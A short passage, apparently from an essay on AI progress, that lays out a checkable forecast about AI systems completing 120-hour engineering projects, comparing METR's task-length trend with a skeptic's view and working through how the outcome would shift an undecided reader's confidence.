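The 120 hours allow for the doubling time to lengthen from four months to about five. A panel would choose the projects from companies' waiting lists before July, and engineers at those companies would decide whether they could use the results without redoing the work. A halt of three months or more at the leading developers would void the forecast, whether or not it seemed to be coming true. Someone who trusts METR's chart as a guide to real work might give the outcome a 70% chance, while someone who shares Naam's view might give it 20%. If the condition is met, ten finished projects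 would raise an undecided person's confidence in the first view from 50% to 78%, and nine or fewer would lower it to 27%.
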